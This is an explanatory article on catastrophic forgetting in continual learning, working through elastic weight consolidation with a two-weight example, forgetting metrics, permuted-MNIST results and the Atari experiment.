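# Catastrophic forgetting in single-pass learning, and the methods that protect important weights: EWC, online EWC and synaptic intelligence

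## How a network forgets when tasks arrive one after another

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks when a neural network trains on later ones. It is the main obstacle to continual learning, in which one network keeps learning from data that change over time. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that updating a network on new data alone damages what it had learned, so companies tend to retrain it from scratch on all the data, even when the first training run was expensive. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in language models, which improved on newly trained tasks but got worse at earlier ones. Mixing real examples of the earlier tasks back into training reduced these losses but did not remove them.

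Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), its variant online EWC, and synaptic intelligence try to prevent forgetting with fewer resources. Each method estimates how much every weight in the network mattered to past tasks, then makes the most important weights hard to change. Whether that can work depends on why networks forget, which is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

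A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. A network that classifies images of digits, for example, takes in a list of pixel values and computes, layer by layer, a probability for each of the ten digits. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small.

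The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each position is one setting of the weights and the height is the loss. The *gradient* is the list of slopes at the current position, one for each weight, and each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. *Gradient descent* subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, which moves them downhill, and then repeats with the new slopes. In practice, each step uses the gradient from a small batch of examples, and training usually runs through the whole dataset many times. The process settles at the bottom of a valley, called a *minimum*, where all the slopes are zero.

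*Curvature* is how quickly the loss steepens as the weights move away from the minimum. For one weight θ with loss ½h(θ − m)², the minimum is at m and the curvature is h. Moving the weight a distance d from m raises the loss by ½hd². If h is 10, a move of 1 raises the loss by 5, and if h is 0.1, the same move raises it by 0.05. With many weights, the curvatures form a table of second derivatives called the Hessian.

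### Two weights, two tasks

Take a model with only two weights, θ₁ and θ₂. Task A has the loss

½[10(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.1(θ₂ − 1)²].

Its minimum is at (1, 1), where the loss is zero. The curvature is 10 along θ₁ and 0.1 along θ₂, so A is a hundred times as sensitive to the one weight as to the other. Task B has the loss

½(θ₁ + θ₂)²,

which is zero wherever the two weights add up to zero. B therefore has a whole line of minima.

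The network first trains on A, and gradient descent reaches (1, 1). It then trains on B without A's data. The slope of B's loss is θ₁ + θ₂ for both weights, so the gradient at (1, 1) is (2, 2). With a step size of 0.1, the first step subtracts 0.2 from each weight and reaches (0.8, 0.8). The slopes there are 1.6, so the next step reaches (0.64, 0.64). Every step shrinks both weights by a fifth, moving them along the diagonal towards (0, 0).

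| Steps on B | Weights | Loss on B | Loss on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.28 | 0.20 |
| 2 | (0.64, 0.64) | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 5 | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.21 | 2.28 |
| 10 | (0.11, 0.11) | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| limit | (0, 0) | 0 | 5.05 |

The network has forgotten task A. The shift in θ₁ accounts for 5 of the final loss of 5.05 on A, and the shift in θ₂ accounts for 0.05, although both weights moved the same distance. Gradient descent had no way to treat them differently. B's loss does not contain the 10, the 0.1 or the point (1, 1), so its gradient carries no information about A.

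The tasks hardly conflict. At (1, −1), B's loss is zero and A's is only 0.2, and EWC steers training towards points like this. Similarly, a full-sized network that forgets the first of two tasks when it learns them in sequence can often learn both if training interleaves their examples. As van de Ven and colleagues stress, this means the forgetting isn't due to a lack of capacity.

### The addition facts

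People who worked on neural networks in the 1980s expected some interference of this sort, but they expected it to be mild. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart guessed in 1986 that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. (In the two-weight example nothing cancels, because every step on B pushes in the same direction.)

In a 1989 study, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 "ones" addition facts (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it had learned them thoroughly. They then trained it on only the 17 "twos" facts and kept testing it on the ones. French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within the first one to five rounds of training on the twos. It was 1% five rounds later, and by round 15 the network got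 none of them right. In the first rounds, the network even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

A second experiment compared the network directly with people. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had asked volunteers to learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective ("dax" with "regal"), and then to learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the old pairs gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a version of the task. After an amount of second-list training that left people still able to recall about half of the old pairs, the network recalled almost none. They tried more hidden units, different step sizes, extra training on the first list and freezing some of the weights, without much success. The contrast with human memory led them to use the word "catastrophic".

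These networks were tiny, and the scoring was harsh because an answer counted as forgotten if any output unit strayed too far from its target. The same year, Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed a gentler test, which measures how long the network takes to relearn the old items. Networks that had apparently lost everything often relearned very quickly, so some trace must have survived. Later work found cases in which the forgetting was more complete. In 2013, two groups confirmed that the problem also occurs in modern deep networks.

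Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another. The networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones also either fell or fluctuated as they learned more, whereas people generally get better at this with study.

French mainly added a diagnosis. A network of this kind keeps everything in one shared set of weights, which lets it generalise to new inputs but also exposes old knowledge to new learning. He argued that the damage grows with the overlap between the internal activity patterns for old and new items, and that sparser patterns reduce it, though the network often generalises less well. He also blamed "weight cliffs", where a small change in the weights destroys earlier learning, and suggested that forgetting would not be a problem if the loss landscape varied smoothly and predictably. That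 seems too strong, because the two-weight landscape is completely smooth and A's loss still climbs to 5.05. Forgetting can happen without cliffs, though they would make it more sudden.

### What "single pass" means

Researchers use the phrase "single pass" for two different procedures, and a result from one doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

In a *single pass over tasks*, the network trains on each task once and has no access to its data afterwards, but it may train on the same examples many times within a task. Most of the evidence on EWC and synaptic intelligence comes from this procedure. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), who introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, shuffled each task's data, processed them in small batches for a fixed amount of training, and then did not train on that dataset again.

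In a *single pass over examples*, each example contributes to one update, alone or in one small batch, and never comes back. Many papers call this online continual learning. Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, write out the strict version. The learner shuffles the n examples of a task and for each one in turn performs

w ← w − γ∇f(w),

where w stands for all the weights, f is the loss on that one example, ∇f is its gradient and γ is the step size. After n such updates the learner moves to the next task, starting from the weights it has reached.

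Under either procedure, some experiments tell the learner when one task ends and the next begins (the *task boundary*), and some don't. In "task-free" versions, the mixture of tasks shifts gradually and there is no sharp boundary, which is awkward for any method that has to pause between tasks to assess what the network has learned.

### What the network has to answer at test time

The same sequence of tasks can also be easier or harder depending on what the network must answer. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), by Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias, describes three cases that the field has largely adopted. The usual example is split MNIST, which divides MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, into five tasks of two digits each, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on.

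| Setting | Does the network know the task at test time? | Question it must answer on split MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Yes | "This is from the first task: is it 0 or 1?" |
| Domain-incremental | No, but the possible answers are the same in every task | "Is it even or odd?" |
| Class-incremental | No, and it must choose among all classes so far | "Which of the ten digits is it?" |

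*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gives everyday examples of each type. Learning the piano and then the violin is task-incremental, because players always know which instrument they are playing. Learning to drive in sunshine and later in snow is domain-incremental. Learning about cats and dogs first and cows and horses later is class-incremental if the learner must then tell a cat from a cow.

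What counts as success depends on the setting. In the task-incremental setting, keeping a separate network for each task would prevent forgetting entirely, so the interesting goal is to outperform separate networks by sharing what the tasks have in common. If each task held a single class, knowing the task would be enough to identify the class. In the class-incremental setting, the network must distinguish classes that never appeared together in training, such as the digits 0 and 8, and the penalty methods perform worst here.

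An experiment can combine any of the three settings with either kind of single pass, so a report of "accuracy after five tasks" means little unless the reader knows which of each was used.

### Measuring what is left

Write a(k, j) for the accuracy on task j, on test images held back from training, after the network has trained on tasks 1 to k. *Final average accuracy* after T tasks is the plain mean over all of them:

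[a(T, 1) + a(T, 2) + … + a(T, T)] / T.

Mean accuracy doesn't show whether a network forgot old tasks or failed to learn new ones. With two tasks, a network scores 50% if it keeps the first perfectly and learns nothing of the second, or if it masters the second and loses the first completely. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, therefore measure *forgetting* separately. For each earlier task, they subtract the network's current accuracy from the best accuracy it ever had on that task, then average over the earlier tasks. Suppose accuracy on the first task is 70% just after the network learns it, 80% after the second task, 60% after the third and 50% after the fourth. Forgetting on the first task is 80 − 50 = 30 points.

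Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, had proposed a slightly different measure, *backward transfer*, which is the present accuracy on a task minus the accuracy just after learning it. In the same example, it is 50 − 70 = −20 points, which ignores the temporary improvement to 80%. The two measures usually give similar results, but a reader comparing papers has to know which one each paper reports.

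Repeated passes over each task's data can make an unprotected network forget more. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network on 20 tasks in sequence, each made up of 1,000 digits rotated by the task's own fixed angle. With one pass over each task's examples, final average accuracy was 53% and backward transfer was −8 points. With two passes the figures were 49% and −25, and with five passes 43% and −40. Together, the two measures give the average accuracy just after training on each task, which was about 61% with one pass, 73% with two and 81% with five. Extra passes therefore improved learning of each new task but caused enough forgetting of old ones to lower the final average. The difficulty of the digits didn't cause the drop, because the same network reached 83% in one pass and 89% in five when trained on all the tasks shuffled together.

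The table for the two-weight example shows the same pattern. After one or two steps on B, the learner has half-learned B and kept most of A. By the time it reaches the minimum of B's loss, it has learned B and completely forgotten A.

In plain training, fewer updates seem to mean less forgetting. The rotated digits suggest this, as do the neural network experiments of Cao and colleagues, in which less data per task went with higher final accuracy and better backward transfer. Yet Cao and colleagues repeat the common belief that forgetting is particularly pronounced in a single pass over examples, because the learner cannot go back to old samples. A learner that makes a single pass over tasks cannot go back to old tasks either, however often it repeats the examples within each task. The strict single pass does make it harder to learn each task well in the first place. It may also leave the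 network short of a minimum, which is inconvenient for a method that needs to measure the curvature there.

### Keeping and learning

A network forgets nothing if its weights never change, but then it can't learn anything new. If the two weights are frozen at (1, 1), A's loss stays at zero and B's stays at 2. If they can move freely, B's loss falls to zero but A's rises to 5.05. Researchers call this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma, where plasticity is the ability to keep learning. The idea predates the addition experiment and applies to any memory, including biological ones.

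Chaudhry and colleagues measure the harm that too much stability does to learning new tasks, which they call *intransigence*. They train a reference network on all the data so far, old and new together, and subtract the continual learner's accuracy on the newest task from the reference network's. The more heavily a method protects old weights, the better it tends to score on forgetting and the worse on intransigence. When this trade-off occurs, as it usually does, Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that either the network has run out of capacity or the method uses the available capacity poorly. The two-weight example is a case of the second, because (1, −1) was available all along.

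Surveys classify the remedies differently, but three families recur, for instance in *Understanding Replay Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026). Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into later training, which imitates interleaving, but *SPARS* (2026) points out that this is difficult when memory is limited or privacy rules forbid keeping the data. Methods with separate weights give each task its own part of the network. Progressive neural networks, for example, add a new network for every task, and McCaffary (2021), in *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, objects that the number of weights then grows with the number of tasks. Penalties on weight change add a term to the new task's loss that increases as weights move away from their old values, and increases more for weights that mattered more to earlier tasks.

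EWC, online EWC and synaptic intelligence are all penalty methods. They keep no old examples, and the network stays the same size. In the two-weight model, the penalty for moving θ₁ should be a hundred times the penalty for moving θ₂ the same distance, and training on B would need only the numbers 10 and 0.1 and the point (1, 1) from A. In a network with a million weights, the loss is not a simple sum of squares and no formula gives the corresponding numbers, so a penalty method can only be as good as its estimate of them.

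## Elastic weight consolidation on permuted handwritten digits

Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind started from the fact that a large network has many weight settings that perform equally well. One of the good settings for task B therefore probably lies close to the setting the network found for task A. In the two-weight model, (1, −1) is such a setting if distance along θ₂ counts for little. Training on B therefore needs a measure of distance that reflects how much each weight matters to task A, and EWC derives one from Bayes' rule.

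### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

A classifier's loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. A network that gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. Summed over a dataset D, the loss is −log p(D | θ), where p(D | θ) is the probability of all the labels under a network with weights θ. Bayes' rule combines p(D | θ) with the *prior*, the distribution over weights before the data arrive, to give the *posterior* p(θ | D), the distribution over weights given the data.

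For two tasks with datasets D_A and D_B, the rule reads

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B | D_A).

The first term on the right is minus the loss on B. The second is the posterior from task A, which serves as the prior for task B. The last does not contain θ, so it does not affect which weights are best. This step is exact and assumes only that the two datasets are independent given the weights. A's data appear only in the posterior, so a learner that stored the whole posterior could discard the data without losing anything. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, describes this as the starting point of EWC and says that a network that updated its full posterior after every task would not forget catastrophically.

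Nobody can store that posterior for a neural network, because it is a distribution over hundreds of thousands of weights with no usable formula. EWC therefore uses the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces a distribution by a Gaussian centred on its peak. Write θ∗ for the weights at the end of training on A. Aich (2021), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, works through the expansion line by line. Near θ∗, the log posterior is roughly a constant, plus a slope term, plus a curvature term. The slope is zero at a peak, which leaves

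log p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant − ½(θ − θ∗)ᵀH(θ − θ∗),

where H is the Hessian, the table of curvatures. A Gaussian has exactly this form, with θ∗ as its mean and the inverse of H as its variance. In the two-weight example the variances are 1/10 and 1/0.1, so the standard deviations are about 0.32 for θ₁ and 3.2 for θ₂. Task A pins down θ₁ fairly tightly and leaves θ₂ almost free.

The approximation is exact if the loss is quadratic. Otherwise it is only good near θ∗, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues called their use of it "crude" in the journal version of their paper. It also assumes that training on A reached a minimum. If training stopped short, the slope isn't zero, but EWC still leaves it out. A smaller omission is the curvature of the prior over the weights before task A, which H should include. *Rethinking Quantum Continual Learning with Quantum Fisher Information* (2026), which rederives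 EWC for quantum neural networks, notes that the classical method either neglects this curvature or absorbs it into the penalty strength.

Computing H directly is expensive, and at an imperfect minimum some curvatures can be negative, which would turn the penalty into a reward for moving away. EWC substitutes the *Fisher information*. For weight i this is the average of

(∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θᵢ)²

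at θ∗, over A's inputs x, with each label y drawn from the network's own predictions. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give three reasons for the choice. The Fisher information matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, it needs only first derivatives, and it can never be negative.

A model with one weight θ shows why the average squared gradient can match the second derivative of the loss. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), and that x = 2 and p = 0.9. The gradient of the log-probability is (1 − p)x = 0.2 if the label is "yes" and −px = −1.8 if it is "no". Labels sampled from the model are "yes" nine times out of ten, so the average squared gradient is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36. The second derivative of the loss is p(1 − p)x², which is also 0.36. The two are always equal in this model, but in a deep network they agree approximately, near a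 minimum where the predictions fit the labels.

The Fisher information also shrinks as a model becomes confident. In the example, it falls to 0.004 at p = 0.999. *Three scenarios for continual learning* gives this as the reason EWC needed extreme penalty strengths on split MNIST, where two digits are so easy to tell apart that the gradients almost vanish.

The last approximation keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which is one number per weight. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 400 units and ten outputs has 478,410 weights. Its full Fisher matrix would have about 229 billion entries, or some 900 gigabytes at four bytes each, against two megabytes for the diagonal. The price is that EWC ignores how a change in one weight could make up for a change in another. What remains is the loss that EWC minimises during task B:

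L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ∗ᵢ)².

If both losses are summed over their examples, Bayes' rule gives λ = 1. Aich introduces other values only to trade off learning B against remembering A, and in practice people tune λ. The penalty acts like a spring with stiffness λFᵢ that pulls each weight back towards its anchor θ∗ᵢ, which is why the method is called "elastic".

### The procedure and its cost

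For two tasks, EWC works as follows:

1. Train on A in the ordinary way until the loss settles.
2. Copy the weights. The copies are the anchors.
3. Go through A's examples once more. For each one, draw a label from the network's predictions, compute the gradient of that label's log-probability, square it and add it to a running total for each weight. Then divide by the number of examples.
4. Discard A's data.
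5. Train on B, adding λFᵢ(θᵢ − θ∗ᵢ) to the gradient of each weight.

The learner needs a signal that A has ended, because the third step uses A's data and final weights together. The method's running time grows in proportion to the number of weights and the number of examples. Most implementations estimate the Fisher information from a sample. For instance, *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) draws inputs from the data and labels from the model.

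EWC stores three numbers per weight: the current value, the anchor and the importance. For the network with 478,410 weights, the two extra numbers take up about 3.8 megabytes. The MNIST training images take up 47 megabytes at one byte per pixel, so protecting one task costs much less than keeping its data. (With three or more tasks, the cost depends on whether each task keeps its own penalty.)

### The two weights, protected

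The importances of 10 and 0.1 in the two-weight example could arise from two training examples in A. Suppose the model outputs √10·θ₁ for one and √0.1·θ₂ for the other, and the loss is half the squared error. This loss corresponds to labels equal to the output plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, so the expected squared gradients, summed over the two examples, are 10 for θ₁ and 0.1 for θ₂.

With λ = 1, training on B minimises

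½(θ₁ + θ₂)² + ½[10(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.1(θ₂ − 1)²].

Setting the slope for each weight to zero gives θ₁ = 1 − 0.1s and θ₂ = 1 − 10s, where s = θ₁ + θ₂. Adding these gives s = 2 − 10.1s, so s is about 0.18, and the weights end near (0.98, −0.80).

| Penalty during B | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 5.05 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Uniform, strength 5.05 | (0.72, 0.72) | 0.41 | 1.03 | 1.43 |
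| EWC, λ = 1 | (0.98, −0.80) | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | (0.99, 0.00) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| EWC, λ = 100 | (1.00, 0.82) | 0.00 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

EWC with λ = 1 moved θ₂ by 1.8 and θ₁ by only 0.02. The uniform penalty, whose strength of 5.05 is the average of 10 and 0.1, pulls equally on both weights. B's gradient also pushes them equally, so they stay equal to each other and can never get near (1, −1). Tuning the strength doesn't help, because 5.05 already gives the lowest sum of the two losses of any uniform strength, and that sum is still eight times EWC's.

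The last two rows show that a large λ interferes with learning B. At λ = 100, the network forgets almost nothing about A but hardly learns B. λ therefore controls the stability–plasticity trade-off.

At λ = 1, the result is exactly what joint training on A and B would give, because the penalty is A's loss. This works because A's loss is quadratic, which makes the Laplace approximation exact, and its curvature is diagonal, so there are no off-diagonal terms to drop. Heckel (2021), in *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations*, proves a more general version. If a model's outputs are linear in its weights, the loss is the squared error and the penalty uses the full curvature matrix with λ = 1, then learning the tasks in sequence gives the same model as training on all the data together. A deep network's loss is not quadratic and its curvature is not diagonal, so how well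 EWC works there has to be tested by experiment.

### Shuffled pixels

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tried EWC on a deep network with permuted MNIST. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. To make each new task, they drew one random reordering of the 784 positions and applied it to every image, leaving the labels unchanged. Every task is therefore to identify the digit in an image, but with the pixels scrambled differently. The scrambled images look like noise to a person, but a fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so each task is as hard to learn from scratch as the original.

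*Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2018) reports that Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced the permuted-digits test in 2013 for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether networks form high-level concepts of the digits that can be reattached to new pixel positions, and found evidence that networks do not.

The EWC paper dates from December 2016 and appeared in the journal PNAS in 2017. In its main comparison, a network with two hidden layers of 400 units was trained on three permutations in sequence, for 20 epochs (full passes through the data) each. With plain gradient descent, accuracy on the first task fell quickly once training on the second began, and fell further with the third. A uniform penalty reduced forgetting considerably, but the network could no longer learn the second task properly. With EWC, it learned the new tasks and stayed accurate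 on the old ones.

In a longer experiment, with 100 epochs per task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared EWC with *dropout*, a standard technique that switches off random units during training. Earlier work had found that dropout reduced forgetting, but had reached reasonable results on at most two permutations. To give dropout a fair test, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, with hidden layers of 400 to 2,000 units. They also stopped training on a task early if the error on all the permutations so far kept rising. Dropout still failed as the number of tasks grew, while the error with EWC rose only modestly. The early stopping rule needs validation images from the old tasks, which a strict single pass over tasks would not allow.

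These results depend heavily on the size of the network. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) collects published figures for ten permutations. EWC kept a final average accuracy of 97% with two hidden layers of 2,000 units, but 84% in a later test with two layers of 100 units. The larger network has about 5.6 million weights and the smaller about 90,000. The smaller network had enough capacity for all ten tasks, since a Bayesian network of the same size reached 97% when it trained on them together.

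The journal version includes a simpler experiment that shows what happens when a network runs out of capacity. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a linear network with 1,000 weights to memorise random patterns one after another, a case they could solve analytically. As the number of patterns approached 1,000, the network trained with plain gradient descent began to forget the first pattern exponentially fast, while the one trained with EWC forgot it much more slowly and retained a larger share of all the patterns. Beyond 1,000 patterns, EWC did worse than plain gradient descent. Its importance values only accumulate, so the weights stiffen until the network can neither recall old patterns nor store new ones. The digit experiments showed no such failure, probably because those networks were well under capacity.

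### Do the tasks share weights?

EWC could succeed by giving each task its own part of the network, or by letting tasks reuse the same weights. To find out which, Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured the overlap between the Fisher matrices of two tasks. They rescaled each matrix so that its diagonal summed to 1, computed a standard distance d between the two, and defined the overlap as 1 − d². For diagonal matrices, this equals the sum over all weights of √(F₁ × F₂), where F₁ and F₂ are a weight's rescaled importances for the two tasks. An overlap of 0 means the tasks rely on entirely different weights, and 1 means their importances are proportional.

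In the two-weight example, A's importances rescale to 0.99 and 0.01. B's curvature is 1 along each weight, so its importances rescale to 0.5 and 0.5. The overlap is √0.495 + √0.005, or about 0.77. Both tasks depend heavily on θ₁, and EWC reconciles them by moving θ₂.

The experiment used a deeper network, with six hidden layers of 100 units, and two kinds of task pair. When the permutation scrambled only an 8 × 8 square in the middle of the image, the two tasks relied on similar weights at every depth. When it scrambled a 26 × 26 square, which is nearly the whole image, the weights important to each task overlapped little in the early layers and more near the output. This fits the tasks, because their inputs look entirely different but their answers are the same ten digits.

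*Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* found a similar division between the lower and upper layers by inspecting the weights of a network trained with variational continual learning, a relative of EWC that learns a mean and a variance for every weight. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units. After ten permutations, it was using only 11 units in the second layer, and the weights from those units to the output did not change between tasks. The lower part of the network was undoing each permutation, and the upper part was classifying digits as before.

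### The 2025 replication

Loke, Quadri, Vivanco and colleagues (2025), at EPFL in Switzerland, repeated the experiment in a paper with the same title as the original. They used two hidden layers of 400 units and added batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer, because it was unclear whether the original experiment had used it. They chose the other settings by cross-validation, in which plain training and the uniform penalty reached about 95% accuracy. The best penalty strength was about 0.01 for the uniform penalty and λ = 1,000 for EWC, but the final EWC runs used 10,000 or 20,000, depending on the task.

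These strengths are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the Fisher values. A uniform strength of 0.01 and an EWC strength of 10,000 pull equally hard on a weight whose Fisher value is one millionth. Very large values of either strength sometimes made the loss diverge, probably because the steps overshot the minimum, as they can in the two-weight example. There, λ = 10 gives a curvature of 101 along θ₁, so with a step size of 0.1 each step overshoots the minimum by about nine times the distance it started from, and the weight diverges.

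On three permutations, EWC protected the first task better than plain training or the uniform penalty, sometimes at a slight cost to later tasks. On ten permutations, its advantage was smaller than the original paper suggests. With a fixed 10 epochs per task, EWC was clearly better on the first task, but its average over all tasks was about the same as for plain training. Plain training forgot little on the permuted digits, which left EWC little to improve. The gap between EWC and plain training was wider on a sequence of digits rotated by 0° to 90° in steps of 10°, where EWC did better on both the first task and the average.

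The replication also used the original recipe of up to 100 epochs with early stopping. Most tasks trained for only about two epochs, because the validation images included the earlier tasks and the error on them soon began to rise. Forgetting had triggered the stopping rule, which was meant to detect overfitting. Short training by itself reduces forgetting, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiment on rotated digits showed, so some of the apparent protection in such experiments may come from the stopping rule.

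Loke and colleagues conclude that they reproduced the benefit of EWC but not the original accuracy. They list their own tuning, architecture and limited computing as possible reasons, and also wonder whether undisclosed training tricks contributed to the near-perfect original results. Their experiments can't determine this because they did not include networks of 2,000 units, the size that produced the 97% figure.

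### Why permuted digits are an easy test

Farquhar and Gal call permuted MNIST an "unrealistic best case scenario" for continual learning. A new permutation is like randomly rewiring every sensor on a Mars rover, whereas real new terrain looks confusingly like the old. They argue that the lack of resemblance between permuted tasks helps penalty methods. A network that has learned only the digits 0 to 4 will often classify a 7 as a 1 with great confidence. For output k, the gradient of the loss is the predicted probability minus the correct value (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others), so confident mistakes produce the largest gradients. Early in training on the new task, these gradients overwhelm the penalty. A scrambled 7 resembles nothing the network has seen, so the network's predictions are less certain, the gradients are smaller, and the penalty can hold the weights in place.

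Farquhar and Gal checked this using variational continual learning. Early in training on the second task, the average entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely they spread over the possible answers, was 0.453 when that task was permuted digits and 0.003 when it was the digits 5 to 9. The network wasn't very uncertain even about the permuted digits, since an even spread over ten answers has an entropy of about 2.3. Gradients in the final layer were also much larger for the digits 5 to 9. When they multiplied the penalty by 10, 100 or 1,000 on split digits with a single set of ten answers, accuracy hardly improved. The penalty apparently pulled the weights in the wrong direction there, as well as too weakly.

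Heckel's geometric explanation is that unrelated permutations turn the digits into patterns nearly at right angles to each other, so what the network learns for one task barely interferes with another. In a simplified model with two classes per task, Heckel proves that EWC and a uniform penalty are each optimal at some penalty strength. For other arrangements of the classes, the error of both methods is at least 1.5 times the lowest achievable, whatever the penalty strength.

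In Heckel's experiments on ten permutations, a network with one hidden layer of 500 units did almost as well with EWC as with training on all the data. Yet the diagonal that EWC uses is a poor approximation of the full matrix here, which has 397,510 rows but a rank of at most 60,000, one for each training image. A uniform penalty on all weights came within 2% of the best possible result.

That last finding seems to contradict the 2016 comparison, in which the uniform penalty prevented the network from learning its second task. But Heckel's penalty was uniform only within groups. The weights and the biases of each layer had separate, carefully tuned strengths, which already give a rough measure of importance. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) tested EWC on permuted and split MNIST and on a set of colour images, and found that weighting by the Fisher information worked significantly better than no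 weighting. The importances help, but a good score on permuted digits is weak evidence that they are accurate. In a much smaller model with 4,704 fixed random features, both EWC and the uniform penalty did much worse than a method that kept a better approximation of the full matrix.

The test is also easy because the answers never change. The correct output for a 7 is "7" under every permutation, so the network can keep its final layer and relearn only the lower ones. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) varied this, tuning λ separately for each setting. EWC reached 95.4% accuracy when the network was told which permutation it was given, and 91.0% when it was not told but the ten answers were shared. It reached 26.3% when each permutation's digits counted as new classes, so that a 7 had a different correct answer under each permutation.

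## Elastic weight consolidation on ten Atari games

In the second experiment in the EWC paper, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network to play ten Atari 2600 games. The permuted-digit tasks all share the same answers, which helps the network, but the same joystick movement can be right in one Atari game and fatal in another. The training data also contain no correct moves to copy. Instead, the network learns by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent acts, receives rewards (here, points) and adjusts its weights to earn more of them.

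The agent was a variant of the deep Q-network, or DQN. The network takes in the last four screens and estimates, for each of 18 joystick actions, the points that will follow if the agent takes that action now, with later points counting for less. The agent usually plays the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the reward that followed plus the best estimate for the next screen. That target shifts as the network learns, unlike the label on a picture of a 7. A DQN can forget parts of even a single game if it learns only from the latest frames, so it stores recent experience in a *replay buffer* and trains on random batches from it.

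### The schedule and the agent

Each experiment used ten games drawn at random from a pool of 19. A separate DQN could reach human level in every game in the pool within 50 million frames. The agent played the ten games one at a time for long stretches, in random order, and returned to each several times. At regular intervals it also played all ten without learning, to measure its performance. The averages cover 40 runs, from ten sets of games with four random seeds each.

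On each game, a score of 0 matches a random player and 1 matches a human, and anything above 1 counts as 1. The total over the ten games is therefore at most 10, and a superhuman score on one game can't make up for a low score on another.

The network had some 6.5 million weights, about four times as many as a standard DQN. Most were common to all the games, but every layer also had gains and biases that belonged to one game only. If W stands for the shared weights and c for the current game, unit i of a layer computes

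yᵢ = (Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢᶜ) gᵢᶜ.

A gain near zero for one game switches the unit off in that game and leaves it on in the others, so the gains can pick out a partly separate subnetwork for each game. One gain and one bias per filter or unit adds only about 2,500 parameters per game.

The agent also kept a separate replay buffer for each game. The paper gives the buffer size as 500,000 experiences in one place and 50,000 in another. Each experience covers four frames, so even the larger buffer would hold only two million frames.

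The agent was not told which game it was playing, so a separate module inferred this and gave EWC the task boundaries it needs. The module kept a statistical model of each game's screens, recording how often each pixel of a shrunken 42 × 42 image took each value. In every short window of time, it updated all the models on the new screens and picked the one that fit them best. That model kept its update and the others reverted, so each model came to specialise in one game. The module always included one blank model and registered a new game whenever that model fit best.

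Each time the game switched, the agent estimated the Fisher information from 100 batches of 32 experiences in the buffer and added a penalty with λ = 400, anchored at the current weights. It did this only for games it had already played for 20 million frames, probably because an earlier penalty would have held the network near weights that still played the game badly.

### Several games, with help

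Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 out of 10 and the agent never learned to play more than one game, whereas with EWC it learned several. Giving the agent the true identity of each game, instead of relying on the module to identify it, improved the total only modestly. Neither version matched ten separate DQNs, each trained on one game.

The curves for the agents with and without EWC began to separate only when the agent returned to games that EWC already protected, so training was not a single pass over tasks. An agent that returns to a partly forgotten game can relearn it from new experience, and this agent also still had some of its old experience in the buffer.

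The results are good evidence that EWC helped a great deal, but they don't show that EWC alone prevented forgetting. The returns to earlier games, the replay buffers and the game-specific gains and biases could all have contributed. Kirkpatrick and colleagues don't specify whether the agent without EWC also had these additions. If it did, the additions weren't enough to prevent forgetting without EWC, but EWC might not have been enough without them either.

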